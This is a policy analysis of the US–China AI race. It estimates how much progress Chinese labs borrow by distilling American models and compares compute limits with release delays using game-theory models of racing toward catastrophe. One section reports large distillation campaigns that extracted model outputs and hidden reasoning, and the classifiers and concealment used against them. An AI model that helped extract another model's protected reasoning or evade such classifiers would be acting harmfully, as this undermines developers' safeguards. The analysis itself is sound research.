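The most widely cited estimate of borrowed progress comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk sets out the reasoning. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Using the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its reasoning model R1, the IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured.

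A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 13/4 = 3.25 months per doubling. This implies that frontier developers' effective computing power, which counts both extra chips and better methods, grows about 13-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but a sixteenth of the leader's chips is therefore where the leader was 13 months ago. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

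The calibration is the weakest step, because applying the results of the R1 experiments to the industry takes a good deal of judgement. In those experiments, DeepSeek distilled its own model, whose full reasoning it could read, into much smaller ones. A company learning from an American model usually sees less of the reasoning and wants to improve a model that is already large and capable.

Two other estimates also imply that distillation removes about half of the lead that would otherwise exist. Fist and colleagues, in an IFP report of August 2026, put the American advantage in computing power at about 10 times and the lead at about eight months, and add that countering distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months. Saif Khan told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The three estimates are not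 independent. Khan's name is on the August report, which attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate" without naming a company.

The two IFP figures are also hard to reconcile. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage is worth 10.8 months, but an eight-month lead plus seven months of distillation is 15 months. The reports may measure computing power differently, one for the top laboratories and the other for whole countries. Even so, a planner who combined the tenfold August advantage with the 13-month conversion would conclude that followers had gained less than three months from distillation.

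ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the measured gap because American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do. If the true gap is nine months and the difference in computing power alone would produce a gap of 13, then followers have borrowed only four months of progress. But ChinaTalk suspects that they have borrowed somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one way to borrow. A nine-month gap is consistent with that much borrowing only if computing power alone would put followers about 16 months behind.

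Chinese developers might also use their chips better, in which case some of the progress that looks borrowed is their own. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing an argument from Anson Ho of Epoch AI that there is little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better algorithms faster than laboratories with many, which can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made important efficiency gains, but American developers can use them too. Kyle Chan leans the other way, arguing in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how Chinese laboratories came to build world-class ones.

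MIRI's numbers provide a rough cross-check. If the computing power needed to reproduce a given capability falls 20-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's supply would have enough to match the leader's present model in about eleven months, even if its supply never grows. That is close to the IFP's figure of 13 months, but across MIRI's interval the estimate ranges from about six months to four years. The 20-fold fall may also already include the effect of distillation, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

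### What the laboratories have reported

Most of the direct evidence of distillation comes from the companies that say their models were distilled. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running campaigns to distil its Claude models. Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the campaigns involved more than 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy organisation SCSP, attributes about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

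Anthropic's September report gave a much higher count, attributing more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them in three months, and ChinaTalk reported that most of Alibaba's messages were aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The June and September periods may overlap, so adding the counts could include some messages twice. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation campaigns.

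These are companies' counts of their own traffic, and SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a model learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train that one small mathematics model, so the February campaign can hardly explain much of DeepSeek's progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a sceptical reading of the February disclosure, judged the impact of the campaigns "very mixed". It acknowledged that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, and that the firms may have used Claude in ways Anthropic did not detect.

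Some of the evidence comes from outside the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations are using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken illicitly from American laboratories, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though that alone could result from training on chatbot text found on the internet.

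*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute how much distillation has contributed to their success. The Communist Party's theory magazine *Qiushi* defended distillation in August as a legitimate technique, but that argument is about property and doesn't settle how much the technique has helped.

The American companies have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers that flag attempts to extract it. In October Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Hindustan Times put the possible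 cost at 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI reported that its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%.

People can get round safeguards of this kind, and Anthropic expects them to. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that preventing distillation would be a continuing problem, like the rest of cybersecurity. Hiding the reasoning also protects less in coding, because the finished program is valuable and a follower can check it by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have borrowed most in coding and are closest to the Americans there. That matters because AI research is largely software work.

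If the defences hold, they will test the IFP estimate. A follower that loses 6.5 months of progress from distillation should fall from about 6.5 months behind to about 13 over the following year or so. If the gap doesn't grow, either distillers have found ways round the defences or distillation contributed less than the IFP thought. Anthropic has claimed that ending distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to the lead that the IFP's figures imply for ending distillation alone.

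### Catching up without overtaking

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told its AI staff not to distil models from outside the company, AI Under Heaven reports. ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before barring distillation of closed models in 2023, and the new rule extended the ban to all outside models. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave a strategic reason, paraphrasing him as saying that distillation merely copies what Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever surpass the leader.

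Others have also argued that a rival that copies the leader will stay behind it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. AI Under Heaven compares China's position to that of the Soviet Union, which stayed permanently behind because its engineers were ordered to copy American microchips exactly. Hindustan Times uses the analogy of a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it.

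A model trained only to imitate another's answers has no obvious way to become much better than its teacher, but no laboratory relies on imitation alone. A follower can use the computing power it saves by distilling for its own research, or continue with reinforcement learning once the copied examples run out. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese laboratories can use reinforcement learning for code, since tests show which programs work. One reader of AI Under Heaven compared followers to racing cars, which save fuel behind the leader and then pull out to pass. The water-skier comparison fits a developer that depends on the leader completely, but the estimates above suggest that relying on the leader removes only about half of the lead Chinese developers would otherwise face.

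ByteDance's decision is also evidence about the size of the effect. Zhang acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, though ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a time because it has other revenue. Falling behind is what one would expect if borrowed progress were substantial, but the evidence is a single company's admission, reported secondhand, and includes no measurement.

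Some followers probably depend on the leader more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parents' products and would suffer less from a cut-off. It noted that Anthropic had not publicly caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since made further accusations, and the largest alleged campaign is Alibaba's, which weakens that part of the argument and suggests that access to a parent's data does not make distillation unattractive.

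### Limiting computing power and delaying releases

The leader can restrain itself by limiting the computing power it puts into development, which slows its own progress. Or it can develop at full speed and wait longer to release each finished model, for instance to test it more thoroughly. ChinaTalk compares these options and does not count release delays as pacing, since capabilities inside the company keep growing. It concludes that compute limits would shrink the American lead without eliminating it, and that release delays would probably preserve the true gap in capabilities and might widen it.

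If *R* is the leader's advantage in computing power and *B* is the progress, in months, that rivals borrow from the leader, then the gap between them is 3.25 × log₂(*R*) − *B* months. Using the IFP figures, the gap is currently 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months.

A compute limit reduces *R*. If the leader halves the computing power it uses for development, *R* falls from 16 to 8 and the lead from computing power shrinks from 13 months to 9.75. The lead shrinks by only a quarter because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Followers can still learn from the models already released. If this still saves them 6.5 months, the gap falls to 3.25 months. If it instead recovers half of whatever lead computing power gives, the gap falls to about 4.9 months.

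A release delay reduces *B* but does not change *R*. If the leader holds every new model for six extra months, followers must learn from models six months older than before. In the most favourable case, they lose a month of borrowed progress for each month of delay, and their best model falls from 6.5 to 12.5 months behind the leader's best internal model. The leader's newest released model is itself six months behind the internal one, so customers still see a 6.5-month gap.

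| Restraint | What happens to borrowing | Gap to the leader's internal model | Gap to its released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half the computing power | Stays at 6.5 months | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Half the computing power | Stays at half the lead | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| A quarter of the computing power | Stays at 6.5 months | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of the computing power | Stays at half the lead | 3.25 | 3.25 |
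| Six-month release delay | Falls by 6 months | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Six-month release delay | Falls by 3 months | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Six-month release delay | Does not fall | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the computing power and a six-month delay | Falls by 6 months | 9.25 | 3.25 |

The table leaves out any ordinary delay before release. It also shows that a delay cannot reduce borrowing below zero. After a twelve-month delay, even a follower that could no longer borrow anything would be 13 months behind the leader's internal model and only one month behind its released one. Past about six and a half months, further delay keeps losing the leader customers without adding to its strategic advantage. For someone who wants slower progress and a lasting internal lead, combining a compute limit with a delay looks better than either alone, since the gap to the internal model can end up wider than it is today.

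The most important assumption behind these results is that all the frontier American developers act together. If only one company holds its models back, followers can distil the next model a competitor releases, and *B* hardly changes.

Assuming that followers lose a month of borrowing for each month of delay is also a best case. Followers want the newest models, and SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude release within a day. But they benefit from gossip, staff moves, cheaper datasets and theft too, which do not depend on a release. They may still have something to learn from models already on the market, so a short delay might slow them only a little.

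The assumption that followers' borrowing from the leader stays in proportion under a compute limit may overstate the leader's lead. Fist and colleagues point out that a small model gains less from distilling a much larger one. So if the leader's models stopped growing while the followers' models kept growing, the followers would get better at copying them. A leader that cut its computing power to a quarter could then have a lead closer to zero than to 3.25 months.

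The arithmetic also holds the followers' own efforts constant, but a company cut off from American models might invest more in original research, as ByteDance says it is doing. Hindustan Times suggests that this could lead American laboratories to regret cutting off their rivals.

### A model that can do AI research

The formula describes a follower that catches up gradually, but a leader's model able to do AI research might let the follower catch up at once. AI Under Heaven argues that if Chinese laboratories distilled a system capable of improving itself, Beijing would never need to copy the United States again. Fist and colleagues expect foreign adversaries to make stealing such a model's weights a high priority, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models.

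The claim is partly true if the follower steals the leader's weights. On the day of the theft, the follower has the leader's best model and the gap is zero. But automated researchers and the experiments they propose both run on chips, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run about a sixteenth as many. If computing power still mattered as much as the IFP figures imply, and the follower stole nothing further, the gap would widen again towards 13 months of progress at today's speed.

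If research came to depend more on good ideas than on the number of experiments, a sixteenfold advantage in chips would be worth less, and the follower might keep pace with the leader. Faster progress would also shorten the time a lead lasts. If automated research made both sides advance five times as fast, a lead equal to 13 months of today's progress would last about two and a half months.

Distilling such a model is harder than stealing it. The student model learns from the outputs it sees, and a smaller student learns less. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories think self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers would not have. But a follower might not need a copy if it could buy access to the model and use it for research. Some followers have already begun using AI for research. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model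 helped with its own training.

A release delay would therefore do the most good with a model of this kind, because it would prevent both distillation and paid use. It would not prevent theft, and keeping a model in-house for six extra months would give thieves six more months to steal it before anyone outside the company has seen what it can do.

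## Predicting whether rivals speed up or slow down

The comparison of compute limits with release delays assumed that rivals' effort would stay the same, but it may change. When a leader becomes more careful, a rival can match it by slowing down or doing more safety work in response, or exploit its caution by maintaining or increasing its own speed to overtake. The leader can be careful for longer than its lead alone would allow if rivals match it, but may lose the lead sooner than it expected if they exploit its caution.

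Several researchers have modelled this choice with game theory. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In these models, whether rivals match or exploit depends on a few quantities, such as how dangerous the technology is and how much a head start is worth, which a planner can at least try to estimate.

### A race with a single winner

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI would cause no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity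 between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the next team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can choose safety of up to *D*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

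With an advantage of *D* = 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to *e* = 0.5 raises that limit to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%, as doubling the leader's advantage would. With *e* = 0.5 and safety at 0.6, the rival is indifferent between overtaking, which would give it 0.3, and conceding, which gives it half of 0.6.

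A leader that chooses a safety level above *D*/*e* loses the race, but this can make disaster less likely. With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, a leader that chooses 0.5 loses to a rival with safety just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the leader chooses 0.9, the rival can win with safety just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. Choosing a very high safety level helps only if the rival can see the leader's choice and no third team is close enough to push the winner's safety down further.

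Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table gives the model's probability of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range as wide as the whole safety scale.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
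| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger because the two most capable are then closer together. The average gap between them is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. There is a small exception when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, because a third team then makes a very capable winner more likely.

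In this model, information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position gains only a little from each cut in safety, but once teams can see that two of them are close, a small cut decides the race. In the table, any information is worse than none, but at lower enmity the race is safer when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

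### A disaster that ends everyone's profits

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose a safety level once, so none can respond if a rival slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a full pause to a flat-out race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk remains during a pause until safety knowledge catches up with existing systems.

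A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end these profits. The results depend on the danger through a single number, the constant rate of disaster that would cost a racing firm as much as the changing rate it actually faces. Two thresholds then determine which outcomes are possible.

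The lower threshold is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the speed of safety. If the danger is below this threshold, the firms race, and neither would slow down even if the other promised to. The upper threshold is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing alone. Above it, even a firm whose rival never slows would gain from slowing down for a while, so a permanent race cannot be an equilibrium. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

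In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which is in the middle zone, and one firm has a small lead. If the leader races, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its present profit. If it slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing once they are level. Compared with racing, a failed attempt lowers the leader's value by 1.5% and a successful one raises it by about 7%, so the leader should try if it thinks the chance of being matched is better than about one in six.

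The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, even in the equilibrium where both firms end up pacing, because a slower follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader. So a planner who sees a rival racing during the leader's slowdown can't yet tell whether the rival is exploiting the slowdown or will also slow down once it catches up. The rival's behavior after catching up is more informative.

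The leader also prefers racing to pacing if the frontier is already far ahead of safety knowledge, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth during which the disaster could still happen. The model assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so it leaves out any way that restraint might speed up safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on races between states, in which waiting allows further learning and so gives a racer another reason to delay.

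Threats can also sustain restraint. If the firms remember each other's past conduct, they can agree to pace, and to race forever if either departs from the agreement. This works in the middle zone, where racing after a betrayal is in each firm's own interest, so the threat is credible. Below the lower threshold, no such threat can keep the firms pacing, because both prefer a race to mutual pacing.

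### Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

This assumes each firm sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can develop a model internally for a time before its release reveals their progress. A firm that stops pacing then builds a head start before its rival can react, and keeps that lead once both are racing.

If the danger is below the lower threshold, pacing fails however short the delay, and above the upper threshold it can survive any delay. Between the two, there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. With the same values of α, β and *g*, a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, and a danger of 0.9, this delay is about the time in which a racing firm's progress would more than triple its profit. At a danger of 0.6, it is only about the time in which that progress would raise profit by a fifth. Rivals who think the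 technology only moderately dangerous therefore need much quicker news of each other than rivals who think it very dangerous.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop, and cannot restart. In this model, danger comes only from advancing, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was about to stop for good. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

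Competition can make firms stop at a much higher technology level. In one example, two firms share a growing market and the disaster rate rises as the technology advances. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their progress, both stop at a technology level of about 1. In one illustration where progress wins market share, the frontier ends up between 1.9 and 3.5. The disaster rate is one and a half times its starting value at a level of 1 and four times its starting value at 3.5.

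When a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and the delay is long enough, both may race for ever, which makes a disaster certain. In the paper's numerical example, a racing firm can expect a disaster after one unit of time, and racing for ever becomes self-enforcing only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Delay matters so little here because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much to each firm as racing for ever. If the technology were less dangerous, a shorter delay would be enough to make racing for ever self-enforcing.

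Doubt about whether the rival is rational does more damage in this example. Suppose each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and news takes two units of time to arrive on average. If each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or race for ever. Above 17%, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, and two rational firms become unlikely to race for ever. At 50%, the chance that they do is at most about 4%.

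Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also prevent firms from stopping. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56, stopping becomes possible again because it is safe enough to go first. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo restraint between rivals who hardly trust each other.

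Permanent stopping is a strong assumption, because a company that pauses a training run can restart it. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that threats to resume could sustain either an early stop or a race beyond the limit. If the danger also persisted after everyone had stopped, as it does in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only a growing risk would give firms a reason to stop. Firms facing a high but constant risk would have less to protect and would race for longer.

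### How far one laboratory's restraint goes

Neither pair of firms resembles the present industry much, and the thresholds have no units that a planner can look up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories and uses months and percentages. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

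In a worked example by the AI Futures Project with three laboratories, the race takes 18 months at a research share of 50% and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the potential gains of all three. Otherwise one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Slowing down makes the race safer because safety knowledge accumulates during the delay. Gan defines the value of a month as the amount of danger removed by one more month of delay, which is 8.3% at a 50% research share. This figure measures accumulated hazard, so it isn't quite a change in the probability of catastrophe. A laboratory acting alone accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate,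 κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

Under a rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25%, because someone wins the prize whatever the speed and the group bears all the danger it creates. Each laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds. The best common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

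The contest for the prize seems to explain most of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but how much depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest then closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan did not measure how much a head start matters. He chose its value, κ, so that the three laboratories would pick a 50% research share, which means the contest accounts for whatever discounting and shared danger don't explain. The split therefore shows what must be true if companies race as hard as he assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

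A plan like Karnofsky's depends on how rivals respond when one laboratory holds back. In this model, if the leader cuts its research share to the level the common rule would set, close to zero, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the leader cuts its share only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%. The rivals follow the leader partway without any agreement or goodwill, only because its restraint changes what they stand to gain.

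When one laboratory holds back, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. But if there are several rivals, the race among them also gets tighter, so extra speed raises a laboratory's chance of winning by more. When *N* laboratories are nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps even if it loses, and speed up if it is worth less. With two laboratories that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, exactly the value in Gan's main calibration, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others. With four it is 8, so the same prize would make rivals speed up if they had computing power left to add, but in the main calibration four laboratories already race at the maximum.

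The number of competitors affects the risk even without any restraint. Two laboratories each choose an 11% research share, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the research share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Four or five choose the largest research share they can, and the chance is 81%. This agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, although Gan's model gives each laboratory its own computing power and divides a fixed amount of danger among them. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the number of laboratories grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

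The models differ on how progress in safety affects the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that advance no faster than safety research give up less. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to better safety research by racing harder, which cancels 26 to 34% of the benefit. If every laboratory raised its safety share to 25%, the racers would spend all their remaining computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 to leave the speed of the race unchanged. The accord covers controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

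Gan also considers an ideal case in which all laboratories publish their capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research adds and slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that real releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also benefit from publication.

### How people behave in a simulated race

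These models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simulated race. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player chose.

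The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players split the prize if they were tied. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

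Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Their regressions suggest that this group chose unsafe development more often, though a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

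In exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the round after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on the specification. If the chance after a safe move were 50%, it would be about 65% to 70% after an unsafe one. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due to similarity between the two players in a pair, or to a shared history that pushed both in the same direction.

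The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a participant was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one specification and not significant in another. After a participant's own unsafe move, the relationship reversed, and being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. Simpler analyses, which assume that being ahead matters equally whatever the players had just done, found no clear effect, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people imitate a competitor's risk-taking, but little evidence that falling behind causes risk-taking.

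The experiment gives little direct evidence about companies. Companies have boards, regulators and months to decide, while the participants made quick choices for small sums in a game that ended after about nine rounds. Unsafe development also endangered only the player who chose it, so nobody had a reason to restrain a rival or fear its recklessness. In the models above, matching a rival is worthwhile because a disaster would harm both. The experimenters also didn't control what each participant's opponent did, and they caution that their estimates aren't causal. A better test for a planner would randomly assign some participants a visibly cautious leader and add a disaster that harms both sides.

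### Facts that help a planner choose a model

The models' predictions differ, so a planner has to decide which model fits a particular rival. The planner can observe some of the relevant facts, at least roughly.

- Whether the rival's managers think a disaster would ruin them too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as *Racing to Ruin* recounts, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Both answers fit the middle zone, in which each would slow down if it expected the other to. A rival that dismisses the danger belongs below the lower threshold, where a leader's example changes nothing.
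- How long each side's internal progress stays hidden. The relevant comparison is with the commercial value of a secret head start over the same period, so a delay of six weeks might be harmless in a slow market and fatal to restraint in a fast one.
- What a rival does when it draws level. Racing while behind fits both matching and exploiting.
- How much arriving first is worth. If customers move freely to whichever model is newest, a month's head start says little about who will lead a year later, and κ is low. Long contracts or a jump in research speed for whoever gets there first would raise it.
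- How many developers could still win, and what the losers would keep. A large prize and few competitors favour matching in Gan's model, while many competitors with comfortable businesses to fall back on favour speeding up.
- How badly a rival would take the leader's victory. Enmity is probably lower between two American companies than between two hostile states. Karnofsky's suggestion that competitors should hold shares in Magma is one way to lower it.
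- How much the rival borrows. None of these models lets a follower learn from the leader's work. A follower that slows after the leader does may simply have less to copy, and would speed up again if it found another source.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower always catches up with a leader that stops. If much of the follower's progress came from the leader, it might take much longer to catch up, and the leader would wait longer to learn whether the follower would stop too. That could reverse one of the paper's conclusions.

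The models have other limits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin* have two firms with identical prospects, and Gan's laboratories are also identical, but real developers differ in money, computing power and how seriously they take the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* and Gan's model award a single prize to one winner, which suits a race to decisive power better than a market in which several companies can prosper. In the 2026 models, firms care about disaster only because they would lose profits, so a company that also cares about everyone else would slow down sooner than the models predict. Fudenberg and Koh think their analysis might apply to the United States and China, but a government may value military advantage in ways that a profit function doesn't capture.

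The parameters are also largely invented. Nobody has measured enmity, the profit lost to a rival's progress, or the value of a month's head start, and the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main case is a judgement. Some of his conclusions fail under different assumptions. For example, if the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium, and with κ at its original value the laboratories race at the maximum. A planner can use these models to see whether a change in the facts would make a rival speed up or slow down, but their thresholds and percentages are not reliable enough to use in a plan.

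## Working out what a slowdown by the leader is worth

A planner who has measured the lead and guessed whether rivals will match a slowdown or exploit it still has to decide how long the leader should wait. Each extra month lowers what Karnofsky calls action risk, by giving the leader more time to make its own AI safe, and raises inaction risk, by giving rivals more time to overtake the leader. A short formula puts the two risks on the same scale.

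### A formula for delay

Suppose the leader could build a dangerous level of AI today but waits *t* months. Let *pL* be the probability that the leader's system causes a catastrophe if the leader gets there first, *pR* the same probability for a rival, and *q* the probability that a rival gets there first. The total risk is

(1 − *q*) · *pL* + *q* · *pR*

Waiting raises *q*, and it lowers *pL* if the leader spends the time on safety. The table uses invented numbers, with *pR* fixed at 0.30.

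| Delay | *pL* | *q* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 3 months | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.165 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.183 |

Three months is the best of these choices. The leader's own system is safest after six months, but by then a rival that started about half a year behind has had time to catch up, and its chance of getting there first has more than tripled.

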